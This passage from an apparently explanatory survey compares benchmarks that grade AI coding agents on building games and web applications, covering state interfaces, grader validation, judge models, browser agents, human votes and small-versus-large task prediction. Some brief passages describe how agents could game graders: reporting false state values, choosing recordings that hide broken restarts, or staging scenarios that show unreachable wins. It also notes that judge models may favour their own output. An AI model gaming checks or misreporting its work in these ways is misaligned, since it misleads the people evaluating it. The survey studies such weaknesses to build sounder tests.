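| The screen shows the remaining charges | The meter matches the number within 0.2 seconds of a dash |
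| Upgrades survive quitting | The maximum number of charges is the same after the game closes and reopens |

The grader needs to read how many charges the player has, but each agent may store that number differently. The design document therefore requires each game to include a state interface, a small piece of code that reports values under fixed names such as `player.charges` and `player.pos`. How the code produces those values is left to the agent. The interface can also restart the game or load a particular state, such as the start of a later level, but it can't act for the player.

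The grader controls the game only by sending the engine simulated input, such as key presses. If an agent wrote a dash function but didn't connect it to Shift, the check would fail.

A game could report false values, by design or by mistake, so the grader compares each reading it uses for scoring with the screen image, a line in the engine's log or a second reading. The first mismatch doesn't count against the game, because a badly timed screenshot can cause one, but if the mismatch repeats, the game fails a check of its interface. If a value is missing, every check that depends on it fails.

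Comparing two readings is the weakest of these methods, because both come from the game. But the values have to stay correct while the grader tries forbidden actions, tests time limits and plays for long stretches. An agent that faked the values consistently would have to write most of the game's rules anyway. *SWE-Game* (2026) also runs matched tests without any input. If the game reaches its ending in those tests too, the player's actions didn't cause it.

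The longest test is the full player journey, in which the grader starts at the entry scene and plays to the ending without loading any later state. The grader follows a list of goals, such as clearing a room or reaching an exit, because a fixed recording of key presses would fail if a character ran slightly faster than in the reference version. For each goal, it reads positions from the state interface and steers towards the target until the goal is complete. It ends the attempt after twice as many inputs as the reference route takes.

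*A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026) uses a similar player, a program that chooses each input from the current state of the game. Winning a game doesn't exercise every rule, so after normal play the benchmark also sets up the situations the player never reached. A game can also break its rules and still reach a proper ending, so *GameLogicBench* (2026) checks the rules of 72 Godot tasks at every step of the simulation.

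Finally, CEGame-Bench closes the game and opens it again as a fresh process. Restarting the game within the same process would reveal the counter that doesn't reset in the eight-box game. But an upgrade that the game keeps only in memory would survive that restart and disappear when the player quits, so the grader has to test both kinds of restart.

The grader steers by reported positions, so it can still reach targets that a player couldn't see. Separate checks of what appears on the screen might catch this fault. In *RollBall*, a rolling-ball game that was one of the submissions, the visible holes didn't line up with the traps, so a trap could go off while the ball was on floor that looked safe. The game scored 57.2 out of 100.

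Of those 100 points, 10 are for integration (whether the project compiles, loads and has its parts in place), 30 for completeness, 20 for mechanics, 20 for "lifecycle" (moving between levels, restarting, saving and reopening), 10 for feedback to the player and 10 for presentation. GPT-5.6 Sol awards the presentation points, but it is also one of the models being tested, so the researchers compare systems on the other 90. A game counts as fully solved only if the player journey reaches the ending, restarting and reopening both work, and every critical check passes.

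### How do the researchers know the grader works?

Before accepting a game into the benchmark, the researchers ran the grader on several versions whose quality they already knew:

| Version | Condition for accepting the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reference game, built by engineers with coding agents | At least 90 points out of 100 | 96.4 on average |
| Equivalent game, built differently by another engineer | Within 2.5 points of the reference | 2.0 points away on average |
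| Untouched starter project | No more than 6 points | 4.1 on average |
| Four mutants of the reference | Grader detects the fault, and unrelated checks change the score by at most 2 points | All 200 detected |

The reference game shows that a high score is possible. The differently built version tests for false rejection, because a grader that depended on the reference's names or structure would score it much lower. The starter and the mutants test for false acceptance. Few of the benchmarks discussed so far check for both errors this systematically.

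The researchers revised any game that missed a condition and tried again, so the results in the table are less impressive than they look. "All 200 detected" was a requirement for inclusion, not an independent estimate of how many faults the grader would find in agents' games. Each game also has only one alternative version, and an agent's design may be stranger than anything an engineer would build.

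The mutants are also fairly crude. Each game has one that doesn't compile, one with broken feedback, one with a broken transition and one that fails to save properly. A simple build check would catch the 50 that don't compile. No group targets broken rules of play, such as a dash that uses two charges instead of one, although mechanics are worth 20 points. *GameLogicBench* makes its mutants by removing one required capability at a time, which tests more directly whether a grader checks the rules.

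### Nearly every project loads, but few can be finished

The researchers ran each of seven systems three times on every game, for 1,050 runs in total. The table shows average scores across all five engines. "Gameplay" combines completeness, mechanics, lifecycle and feedback.

| Model and scaffold | Integration (of 10) | Gameplay (of 80) | Total (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 9.9 | 55.1 | 65.0 |
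| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex CLI | 9.5 | 31.5 | 41.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 9.0 | 29.3 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek Harness | 9.9 | 28.3 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Codex CLI | 9.3 | 25.8 | 35.1 |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 8.7 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex CLI | 8.1 | 17.7 | 25.8 |

The reference games averaged 87.3 of the 90 points.

A build check would rate most of these systems nearly equal. Their integration scores differ by less than two points, and the average on each engine is between 8.9 and 9.7. DeepSeek V4 Pro in its own scaffold ties with GPT-6 Astra on integration, although Astra earned almost twice as many gameplay points.

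The grader reached the ending in 16% of runs, or about 170 of the 1,050, and 4% were fully solved. These figures are much lower than you would expect from the average scores because one broken connection can make a game impossible to finish, even though the grader can still load a later level and give credit for what works there.

In one platform game made with Unreal Engine, the project compiled and the interface showed sensible values, but the player and the enemies stood below the room. The player could not reach the goal, and the game scored 15.2 out of 100.

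The typical fault seems to change as systems improve. The researchers divided the 35 combinations of system and engine into thirds by score and identified each one's weakest part of gameplay. The most common weakness in the lowest third was completeness, meaning much of the game didn't exist. In the middle third it was mechanics, and in the top third it was lifecycle. Strong systems build a game that plays well but breaks when the player restarts it or moves to another level.

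This pattern is plausible but is based on small counts. In the lowest third, completeness was weakest in five combinations and mechanics in four. In the top third, lifecycle was weakest in five, while mechanics and feedback were each weakest in three.

### Do the same systems do well on every engine?

Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. It considers every possible pair of systems and counts how many pairs are in the same order in both rankings:

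```
tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs
```

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Seven systems make 21 pairs. Between Godot and Roblox Studio, 17 of these pairs are in the same order and four are in the opposite order, so tau is (17 − 4)/21, or 0.62. Between Roblox Studio and Unreal Engine, 12 are in the same order and nine are in the opposite order, so tau is 3/21, or 0.14. Tau for every other pair of engines is between these two values, so no two engines give the same ranking.

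GPT-6 Astra came first on all five engines, so the rankings differ only below it. Without Astra, nine of the remaining 15 pairs are in opposite orders on Roblox Studio and Unreal Engine, and tau is −0.2. Five of those nine reversals involve DeepSeek V4 Pro in Codex CLI, which ranked second on Roblox Studio and last on Unreal Engine. The scaffold was partly responsible, because the same model in DeepSeek Harness scored about 20 points higher on Unreal Engine and 22 points lower on Roblox Studio.

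The rankings don't establish that the engines caused these differences, because each engine had its own ten games. Two sets of ten Godot games might also rank seven systems differently. The researchers checked that random variation between runs couldn't explain the disagreement, but they don't report how much the choice of games affects a ranking. Splitting each engine's games in half and comparing the two rankings would give a rough estimate.

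They did run an experiment that keeps the game the same. For each pairing of Unity or Unreal Engine with one of the other three engines, five of the systems built ten games in both engines. Five of the ten came originally from each engine. The table shows how many more points, out of 90, the games scored in Unity or Unreal Engine:

| | Defold | Godot | Roblox Studio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | +11.6 | +10.4 | −4.3 |
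| Unreal Engine | +21.2 | +21.5 | +8.5 |

When the seven systems built the same ten games in both engines, they averaged 49.0 points with Unreal Engine and 27.8 with Defold. In the main results, where each engine had its own games, they averaged 33.7 with Unreal Engine and 38.6 with Defold, which made Unreal Engine look harder. The games designed for Unreal Engine were evidently more demanding, so average scores for different games are of little use in judging which engine is easier.

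The researchers think Unity and Unreal Engine help because their compilers report wrong types and missing references before a game runs. Defold and Godot reveal many such errors only during play. Kimi K3, which never ran or looked at its games, scored 55.7 on Unity but about 6 on Defold, where none of its games worked. These scores fit the explanation, although the Unity and Defold games were different.

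Another possible reason is that models have seen more C# and C++ than GDScript, Godot's own language. The starter project and the manual also changed with the engine. Even within one engine, the form of the code can make a large difference. When Wu and colleagues also set their ten Blueprint tasks in C++, with the same gameplay tests, completion rates were 30 points higher in C++ with one set of editing tools and 43 points higher with the other.

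### Making agents play their own games

No system spent more than 13% of its steps running the game and looking at it, and Claude Opus 5 spent only 2%. Playing more doesn't guarantee a good game, though. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in the same scaffold, both spent about 13% of their steps this way, but Astra scored 30 points higher.

The researchers wrote a set of instructions and helper programs, called Game Completion Boost, that makes an agent test its work as a player would. The agent first turns the design document into a list of checkpoints. It plays through each one with real input, compares the screen with the game's reported state, and repairs what fails. When a file changes, the helper programs cancel any earlier passing results that the change could affect, so the agent has to test those parts again. If a repair breaks something that used to work, they restore the previous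 version.

They tried it with three models on 15 difficult games, within the same hour. The comparison is with the best of each game's three earlier runs:

| Model | Without (of 90) | With (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.6 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.7 | 34.0 |

These are large gains over a baseline that favours the earlier runs, and most of the added points came from gameplay. But the same people wrote the instructions and designed the benchmark. The instructions include a complete playthrough and a reopening of the game, both of which the grader tests, so some of the gain may come from directing agents towards what earns points. The design documents already mention those requirements, so the agents didn't learn any hidden answers. Nobody has yet tried the method with GPT-6 Astra, which has less room to improve.

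### Is the comparison with the reference games fair?

Engineers working with coding agents spent 6 to 14 hours on each reference game, while the agents being tested had one hour. The researchers reply that about nine in ten runs finished before the limit, and that the rest, which averaged 16.3 points, had mostly stalled or were repeating themselves. More time would probably not have helped those runs.

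The reply is weaker for the runs that ended early. The agents' instructions begin with a warning, in capital letters, that the process stops after 3,600 seconds with no extension. An agent might respond by planning a simpler game or by delivering early to be safe. The gains from playtesting show that agents could have made much better use of the hour. A few longer runs could show whether they would approach the reference scores in ten hours.

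The reference average is also high by design, because a game entered the benchmark only if its reference scored at least 90 out of 100. That average shows that the tasks are possible, but not how often engineers with coding agents would succeed on a first attempt.

Another objection is that the state interface is extra work that nobody who just wanted a game would request. The burden seems small, since 94% of the projects had an interface that responded with the required names. But a playable game without one would lose most of its points, which would be a false rejection. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) has the same trade-off for browser games, since the agent must build an interface that a person specified in advance along with the game.

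*3D GameDev Arena* (2026) avoids the requirement by writing separate tests for each finished game. The test writers study the game's code to find out how to control it, but take the expected results only from the specification. A reviewer can correct the tests but can't change the game. Writing separate tests leaves agents free to organise their work as they like, but the verdicts may be inconsistent, as with the validation agent in Senior SWE-Bench. The tests also don't use screenshots, so they can't check whether the player would see what is happening.

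The small number of games limits the engine comparison more than the main result. Ten games per engine are too few to separate systems with similar scores, but more games would probably not close a 37-point gap in gameplay or make the 16% completion rate high.

Adding games would take a lot of computing. Each run needs a full engine and up to an hour of machine time, whereas a HumanEval test takes a fraction of a second. On Unreal Engine, a single run can use tens of millions of tokens. These requirements make it hard for outsiders to repeat the study or to run each system often enough to measure its reliability.

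The method also depends on a fifteen-section design document, which few people would write before asking for a game. A shorter request would leave more decisions to the agent and give the grader fewer requirements to check.

The score also does not measure whether a game is fun. A dull game can get full marks by meeting every requirement, and an agent would lose points for replacing a tedious rule with a better one.

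## Can a judge model or a human reviewer replace fixed checks?

Some qualities people want in a game are hard to test with a fixed check. A program can confirm that a health bar shows the right number, but it can't easily tell whether a player would notice the bar during a fight, or whether the characters, scenery and menus look like they belong together. Zheng and Bordes (2026) found a similar problem in *VoxelCodeBench*, where models wrote code to build 3D objects in Unreal Engine. Getting the code to run was much easier than getting the shapes right. Their platform supports human assessment as well as automatic measures.

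Researchers have tried three substitutes for fixed checks. A judge model can score screenshots or recordings against a rubric, which is a written list of requirements with instructions for awarding points. An agent can explore the software, choosing what to try next based on what it sees. People can compare two models' work and vote for the better one.

### GameCraft-Bench

Luo and colleagues used a judge model in GameCraft-Bench (June 2026), which has 140 Godot tasks covering 15 kinds of game, from platformers to horror. Twelve experienced players wrote the tasks and built a minimal version of each game to check that the task was possible. The agent gets a description that reads more like a pitch than a list of requirements. It doesn't see the matching rubric, which has at most 24 items.

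One task is *Strategy: Skirmish*, a turn-based dark-fantasy battle game played on a grid. One rubric item requires that the player can select a soldier, see which squares it can reach and move it to one of them. Another requires squares, soldiers and targets to look different enough that the player never has to guess which moves are legal. A fixed check could cover most of the first item but very little of the second.

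The agent has two hours. It delivers a Godot project and one to ten input recordings, which are lists of timed clicks and key presses. Grading has five steps:

1. The grader launches the project. If it doesn't start, or no recording is valid, the score is zero.
2. For each recording, the grader starts a fresh copy of the game, replays the input and films the screen.
3. It takes two frames per second from up to 20 seconds of each film.
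4. The judge model, GPT-5.5, scores every rubric item from 0 to 1 according to how clearly the frames show it.
5. The grader combines the scores from different recordings. It takes the best score for features that only need to appear once, and the average for qualities that should last, such as readability.

The items belong to four categories: core mechanics (M), content depth (D), functional visuals (V), which means readability and feedback, and art and presentation (A). The final score is:

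```
score = build × (0.15 × M + 0.35 × D + 0.15 × V + 0.35 × A)
```

Here "build" is 1 if the submission passed the first step and 0 if it didn't. These are the average scores in percent:

| Model | Overall | Mechanics | Content | Visuals | Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.46 | 55.34 | 39.48 | 42.78 | 36.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.49 | 54.36 | 38.61 | 41.84 | 32.94 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.65 | 39.76 | 28.07 | 33.66 | 27.99 |
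| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 24.10 | 32.33 | 22.59 | 27.45 | 20.65 |
| GLM-5.1 | 18.29 | 25.23 | 17.80 | 21.14 | 14.59 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 10.95 | 14.27 | 9.92 | 14.92 | 8.85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.15 | 2.25 | 1.69 | 1.97 | 2.63 |

Claude Opus 4.7's four weighted parts are 8.30, 13.82, 6.42 and 12.90, and add up to 41.44. The published score is 0.02 higher, perhaps because a few tasks don't use the default weights. Equal weights would give 43.6, so the extra weight on content and art isn't the main reason for the low scores.

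Every model except DeepSeek did better on mechanics than on content or art. Luo and colleagues conclude that agents can often make recognisable pieces of a game but struggle to assemble them into a complete one.

The categories overlap, however. In *Strategy: Skirmish*, the item about moving soldiers gives at most half marks if the game draws everything with plain shapes, no matter how well the moves work. An item about the variety of soldiers has the same limit, and the instructions for task writers recommend this limit in general. The eight-box game is made of coloured squares, so it could never get full marks for mechanics under such a rule. The models' mechanics are therefore probably somewhat better than these scores suggest, and some of the weakness in content may be a lack of artwork.

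### Is the judge accurate?

To test the judge's consistency, Luo and colleagues had GPT-5.5 score the same recordings ten times for two kinds of game. The average scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 had standard deviations of no more than half a point out of 100. Random variation in the judging is therefore much too small to explain the score differences between most of the models.

They also had people score replays of Kimi K2.6's games in three categories, 13 games in all. The last four columns show how many points higher the judge's score was:

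| Games | People | Judge | Mechanics | Content | Visuals | Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 18.8 | 18.5 | +2.3 | +1.5 | −6.1 | −0.7 |
| Idle | 32.9 | 41.7 | +6.3 | +12.2 | −3.1 | +11.5 |
| Racing | 17.4 | 19.8 | −2.9 | +3.4 | −8.3 | +8.2 |
| All 13 | 22.7 | 26.0 | +1.9 | +5.4 | −5.9 | +5.8 |

The overall gap of 3.3 points is smaller than the gaps for content, visuals and art because the judge scored some things too high and others too low, and these errors partly cancelled out. For card games, the judge's total nearly matched the human reviewers' total, although it scored visuals six points lower. For idle games, which largely play themselves, the judge's total was almost nine points too high.

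A judge model can be consistent and still be wrong. If it scores a picture of a shop as a shop where the player can buy things, it will probably make the same error ten times, and averaging the ten scores won't help. Only comparing its scores with people's, or testing it on games whose faults are already known, can reveal this kind of error.

Luo and colleagues call their comparison preliminary. It covers only one model, so it can't show whether the judge inflates every model's scores equally. If it does, the ranking holds even though the scores are too high. Claude Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by two points, but 1.4 of those come from art and presentation, where the judge and the human reviewers differed by nearly six points, so the lead is weak evidence that people would prefer Claude's games.

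GPT-5.5 is also both the judge and one of the models being judged, and language models are known to favour their own output. It came second, so any such bias didn't put it first, but another judge might have placed it further behind. Scoring the same frames with another company's model would be an inexpensive way to check.

### Recordings chosen by the agent

Luo and colleagues use recordings because otherwise the grader would have to work out how to play each game, and scores would depend on how well it played. But recordings also let the agent decide what the judge sees. For example, if restarting the game breaks it, the agent can leave restarts out of the recordings.

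Agents can also define "scenarios" that load a situation, such as a battle that is nearly won. A 20-second recording can then show the end of a long game, but it doesn't show that a player could get there. In the eight-box game, a scenario could begin with seven boxes owned and the player next to the last one. The judge would see a win, even if the eighth box were out of sight in normal play.

Frames half a second apart can miss brief events. They can't show, for example, whether a player has to wait 0.4 seconds between dashes, as one CEGame-Bench game requires.

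A good game can also lose marks because of its recordings. The agent has no access to the rubric, so its recordings may leave out a working feature, and the judge gives zero for anything they don't show. Five of MiMo-V2.5-Pro's games started properly but scored zero because the agent had supplied no recordings. DeepSeek V4 Pro often ignored or misapplied the recording requirement, so its score of 2.15% is weak evidence of how good its games were. In the same scaffold, it earned 35.1 of 90 points on CEGame-Bench, which doesn't require recordings.

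### An agent that plays in a browser

In *WebGameBench* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents build 111 browser games from detailed specifications, and a second agent, based on GPT-5.4, grades them. The grader has to discover how each game works. It opens the game in Chrome, works out what to check from the specification and has up to two hours to play. It labels the game "excellent" if it meets the main requirements fully and reliably, "usable" if it is playable despite minor defects, and "unusable" otherwise.

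Claude Opus 4.7 did best. 76.9% of its games were at least usable, but only 20.2% were excellent.

Five people reviewed 43 of the games, with two separate tests of each. The agent agreed with them on whether a game was usable in 85.0% of cases at its highest reasoning setting, but in only 66.7% at the medium setting, so the quality of the grading depends on how much computing the evaluators use. Even at 85.0% agreement, a difference of a few points between two models is hard to interpret.

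Agreement fell to 50.0% when all three labels were counted separately. People rated 12 games excellent that the agent rated usable, so the 20.2% figure is probably too low by human standards.

The reviewers may have missed some faults, though. They said that scoring and level changes in one Tetris-like game were hard to check in a short session. The agent changed the game's state so that the score was just below the target, then made the final move with a real key press. The score reached the target, but the level didn't advance. You et al. allow the agent to change the state this way as long as it confirms the new state and performs the last step as a player would.

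### Starting in the middle of the game

*GameGen-Verifier* (Jia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole method on this shortcut. Each check has a starting state, a few actions and an expected result. For the eight-box game, the grader could set the count to seven, place the player beside the last white box, press the D key and look for the win message.

A model first reads the game's source code to find out which variables to change, much as Senior SWE-Bench's validation agent reads a patch before writing tests. Each check runs in its own copy of the game, so many checks can run at once. A judge model examines the resulting screenshots, and a program compares values where the game exposes them.

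Jia and colleagues tried the method on 100 browser games written by Claude Opus 4.6. Three people played each game and decided by majority which requirements it met. The comparison is with an agent that played the game normally and had to keep going until it had a verdict on every requirement or ran out of retries. Both methods used GPT-5.4:

| | Agent playing normally | GameGen-Verifier |
|---|---|---|
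| Agreed with people | 58.8% | 92.2% |
| Passes that people also passed | 96.8% | 91.2% |
| Working requirements it passed | 48.4% | 100% |
| Average time | 7,356 seconds | 443 seconds |

GameGen-Verifier's 92.2% agreement with people is less impressive than it looks because the games met most of their requirements. GameGen-Verifier passed everything that people passed, so the 7.8% of requirements on which they disagreed were all failures that it accepted. These made up 8.8% of its passes, so it must have passed about 89% of the requirements, while people passed about 81%. A grader that passed everything would have agreed with people about 81% of the time.

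People marked the other 19% as failed, and GameGen-Verifier accepted about two fifths of those. By the same arithmetic, the agent that played normally caught nearly all the failures but failed to confirm half of the requirements that worked, often because it couldn't play well enough to reach them.

GameGen-Verifier accepts so many faults partly because it passes a requirement unless a check exposes a problem. Its starting states can also hide faults. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that putting a game directly into a state bypasses the play needed to reach it. A boss fight can work when the grader starts there, even though a locked door keeps every player from reaching it. The method also needs access to the source code, and Jia and colleagues haven't yet tried it on Godot, Unity or Unreal Engine.

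### Judging 3D worlds

*WorldCoder-Bench* (2026) has 2,026 tasks in which a model builds an interactive 3D world on a web page. In one task, the player throws a basketball, holding the space bar to set the power and using the arrow keys to aim. A screenshot can show the ball and the hoop, but not whether the ball keeps the right share of its speed when it bounces.

The benchmark therefore relies on fixed checks. Each world must report values such as the ball's position and the score under given names. A script performs a series of actions and compares the values before and after each one. The researchers tested these checks on versions with deliberate faults, such as altered physical constants, and revised any checks that missed the fault.

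GPT-5.4 had the best result on 205 difficult tasks, with a score of 27.8%, and scored 42.1% on a broader set of 1,621 tasks. On the difficult tasks, it passed 66.2% of the checks for required controls and similar features, but only 26.3% of the checks on what happened after an action.

The researchers then graded 1,434 of the worlds in two other ways. A judge model given only screenshots passed 2.7% of them. An agent that took eight steps to explore each world and inspect its code passed 49.7%. It passed 45.6% of the worlds that had scored below 30% on the fixed checks. The screenshot judge cost about 25 times as much as the fixed checks, and the agent about 200 times as much.

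Neither alternative ranked the worlds much like the fixed checks did (rank correlations of −0.07 and 0.11). This doesn't show that the fixed checks were right. The researchers examined 596 cases in which a world passed none of the checks on the effects of actions. In 42.8% of them, the main problem was that the world reported values under the wrong names or in the wrong format. The instructions had specified both, so this was a real error, but a player might never notice it. People would have to try a sample of the worlds to determine which grader was more accurate.

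### Web applications

Browser agents can also run short, precise tests instead of exploring freely. In *EvoWeb*, Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026) had 14 models build 32 web applications, each through ten successive requests. In one request, the owner of a page of links asks for a way to pin favourites to the top. After each follow-up request, a browser agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs five tests: three of the new feature, one of whether it works with an earlier feature, and one repeated from an earlier round. To test two features together on the page of links, the agent moves a link in the editor and checks that the preview changes too.

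Claude Fable 5 scored 0.694 out of 1 and Kimi K3 scored 0.684, a difference too small to rank them. In a breakdown for eight of the models, all eight did worst on the tests that joined two features, averaging 0.51, compared with 0.55 for new features and 0.58 for repeated tests. Tests of separate parts tend to miss faults that appear when features are combined.

Nukrai and colleagues repeated the grading with judge models from three other companies. Each new judge reversed the order of only two or three of 28 pairs of models, and the models in those pairs had close scores. None of the judges favoured its own company's models. The scores did change, so a 0.6 from one judge isn't equivalent to a 0.6 from another.

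EvoWeb takes its testing method from an earlier benchmark, WebGen-Bench. According to Nukrai and colleagues, WebGen-Bench found that the browser agent's verdicts agreed with people's 86% to 94% of the time. EvoWeb uses a stronger model to run the tests, but its applications also grow with every request, so its agreement rate could be higher or lower.

After checking about 200 early runs, the researchers ruled out tests that involve dragging, sliders, hovering or moving around with the keyboard because of the agent's limits. An agent with these limits couldn't test most action games.

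### Human votes

In LMArena's *WebDev Arena*, which has since become Code Arena, people described a web application, two models each built it, and people voted for the better version. Voters don't need a rubric and can respond to anything they notice, including whether the result is pleasant to use. On its *Text Arena (Coding)* page, Epoch AI describes the measured ability as making an appealing application that works as the user intended.

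The leaderboard turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates how likely one model is to beat another. On the scale such leaderboards normally use, the formula is:

```
chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))
```

The Arena (2026) leaderboard had 391,241 votes on 90 models by 19 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 1654, while the much cheaper GLM-5.2 had 1593. If the site uses the normal scale, people would choose Claude's version over GLM-5.2's about 59% of the time.

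Votes give repeatable results only in large numbers. On LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025), a model with 1,647 votes had a margin of error of ±17 points, and one with 9,824 votes had a margin of ±9. First place was clear, but the order of the next four models wasn't.

The scores are also relative. If neither application saves the user's data, one of them can still win. Voters may not notice this unless they close the page and come back, but they see an attractive design immediately. A high score therefore shows that people preferred a model's work to the alternatives, not that the work did what they asked.

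*WebDevJudge* (2025) compared judge models' verdicts with human preferences between web applications and concluded that the models couldn't yet replace people. Models have improved since then, but the disagreements over GameCraft-Bench's art and WebGameBench's "excellent" label suggest that overall quality is still hard for them to judge.

The table compares the four kinds of grader.

| Grader | What it observes | Repeatability | Cost | Typical error |
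|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks | Chosen values and events | High if the artifact and its surroundings behave the same way each time | Low to run, high to write | Misses faults nobody thought of, rejects unexpected names or formats |
| Judge model | Screenshots or sampled frames | Very high on the same evidence | Moderate | Misjudges content and art, misses brief or invisible faults |
| Exploring agent | Whatever it manages to reach | Depends on its route and reasoning effort | High, sometimes two hours per game | Can't confirm features it fails to reach, accepts plausible but broken work |
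| Human votes | Whatever voters notice in two versions | High only with thousands of votes per model | Many people's time | Rewards appeal over hidden correctness, can prefer one broken version to another |

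## Do scores on small tasks still predict performance on whole systems?

There is a good case for keeping small benchmarks. HumanEval's tests are quick and repeatable, so evaluators can run thousands of such tasks and get results that are hard to dispute. The tasks also test a skill that larger work needs, since a model that can't write a correct function is unlikely to write a working game. Models that are good at one kind of task also tend to be good at others. A test can predict who will do a job well without resembling the job. For example, a vocabulary test can probably rank a class of pupils by reading ability, even though it doesn't require them to read a book.

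Large tasks can also be too hard to rank models. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) ran SWE-bench Verified on six base models, which hadn't yet had the later training that teaches them to follow instructions and use tools. Five solved nothing. The other solved 20.2% of the tasks, but its fully trained version ranked only fourth among the six fully trained models.

### Level, ranking and gain

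"Small tasks predict large ones" could mean that the score predicts how often a model succeeds on whole systems (the level), that it puts models in the right order (the ranking), or that raising one score raises the other (the gain). Here is an invented example:

| Model | Short functions solved | Games finished |
|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 30% |
| B | 90% | 12% |
| C | 80% | 4% |
| B after more training on short functions | 95% | 12% |

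A, B and C ranked in the same order on the functions as on the games, so a customer who only wanted the best of the three could have skipped testing on the games. But a customer who expected B to finish nine games in ten would have greatly overestimated it. The extra training raised B's function score by five points but did not help it finish more games.

Someone who knew how models A and C scored on both small tasks and whole systems could draw a curve through those scores and use model B's small-task score to make a reasonable guess at its whole-system score. A small test can therefore help predict performance on whole systems, but only after someone has tested other models on them.

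### PolyCodeEval

HumanEval and a game benchmark differ in language, subject and grader as well as task size. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids many of these differences by taking tasks of different sizes from the same 58 open-source projects, in Python, JavaScript, Java, Go and C++. The smallest task is to write one missing function, 29 lines long on average. The next is to fill in a whole file, which averages 898 lines. In the two largest, an agent writes the entire repository, about 2,464 lines, either from a description alone or with a skeleton that supplies the folders, files and interfaces.

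To test a function or file, the grader puts the new code back into the original project and runs the relevant tests. It tests whole repositories only through their public interfaces, such as commands, so the agent can organise the internal code differently from the original. The table shows the share of tasks for which the agent's code passed every test. The agents are Codex, using GPT-5.4, and Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

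| Task | Number of tasks | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function, model alone | 2,324 | 48.8% | 40.4% |
| One file, model alone | 150 | 55.3% | 57.3% |
| One file, agent | 150 | 76.7% | 56.7% |
| Repository with skeleton, agent | 58 | 29.3% | 31.0% |
| Repository from description, agent | 58 | 20.7% | 22.4% |

The function scores are a poor guide to success on whole repositories. They are much higher than the agents' success rate on repositories, which was about one in five. Multiplying them, as if each of the 40 or so functions in a repository succeeded independently, gives an estimate that is much too low, probably because the agents could correct their own work and the interface tests don't check every function.

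Both models also did better on files than on single functions. Part of the reason seems to be that the larger task gives the model more context for the code it is writing. Yang and colleagues compared individual functions from the generated files with the same functions written alone. GPT-5.4's pass rate was 55.0% for functions from files and 50.1% for functions written alone, while Sonnet's rates were 51.6% and 40.2%.

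The ranking appears to change between functions, where GPT-5.4 leads by eight points, and repositories, where Sonnet leads by a single repository out of 58, both with and without the skeleton. If the tasks were independent, the margin of error would be roughly ten points for a score near 20% on 58 repositories, and two points for the function scores. The agents also complicate the comparison, since 20 of Claude Code's 150 runs on the file tasks produced nothing the grader could evaluate, in some cases because they ran past a ten-minute limit.

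Even the 2,324 functions don't give one stable ranking. Yang and colleagues also tried programs that search the project for relevant code and add it to the prompt. These are the scores with two of them:

| Source of context | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 40.4% | 50.7% |
| RepoCoder | 71.7% | 58.7% | 65.9% |
| AlignCoder | 50.3% | 59.4% | 36.7% |

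Each row has a different winner. With that many tasks, chance is unlikely to explain most of these differences. As with scaffolds, the software around a model affects its rank.

Small tasks are attractive because they cost less to run. In PolyCodeEval, GPT-5.4 without added context cost about two cents per function, while Codex cost 26 cents per repository. The study is good evidence that absolute scores don't carry over from functions to repositories, but two models and 58 repositories are too few to settle whether rankings do. IaC-Eval found an even larger gap between GPT-4's scores on Python functions and on cloud configurations.

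### From methods to classes

*ClassEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier benchmark, compared more models. It contains 100 Python classes with tests, which took about 500 person-hours to write. One class simulates a vending machine. Some of its tests check a single method (a function in the class), such as buying an item, while another inserts a coin, buys a Coke, restocks the machine and checks the display.

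These are five of the ten models for which they had both HumanEval and class scores:

| Model | HumanEval | Whole classes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.4% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.9% | 27% |
| WizardCoder | 59.8% | 11% |
| Instruct-StarCoder | 34.1% | 10% |
| SantaCoder | 14.6% | 10% |

Du and colleagues' figures for ten models give a rank correlation of about 0.9 between HumanEval and ClassEval, and the same two models came top on both. Their conclusion that skill at writing single methods doesn't reliably reflect skill at writing classes is therefore a little too negative about the ranking. Further down the ranking, though, the size of a model's lead on HumanEval said very little about its lead on ClassEval. WizardCoder beat SantaCoder by 45 points on HumanEval but by only one class out of 100 on ClassEval.

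*ClassEval-Pro* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which follows ClassEval with a set of 300 longer classes, reports similar results for newer models. The best model, Qwen3-480B, got 84.2% of methods right but only 45.6% of classes. GPT-5.1, the weakest of the five tested, got 61.3% of methods and 27.9% of classes. All five models ranked in the same order on both measures, partly because both scores come from the same programs and a class with a broken method can't pass.

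The models' ranking again depended on the procedure. GPT-5.1 scored 17 points below Kimi K2 on whole classes when the models wrote each class in one go, but six points above it when they started with the methods that other methods depend on.

### Is there one general ability?

If a single ability explained most differences between models, almost any decent test would rank them correctly. Researchers look for such an ability with principal component analysis, whose first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models.

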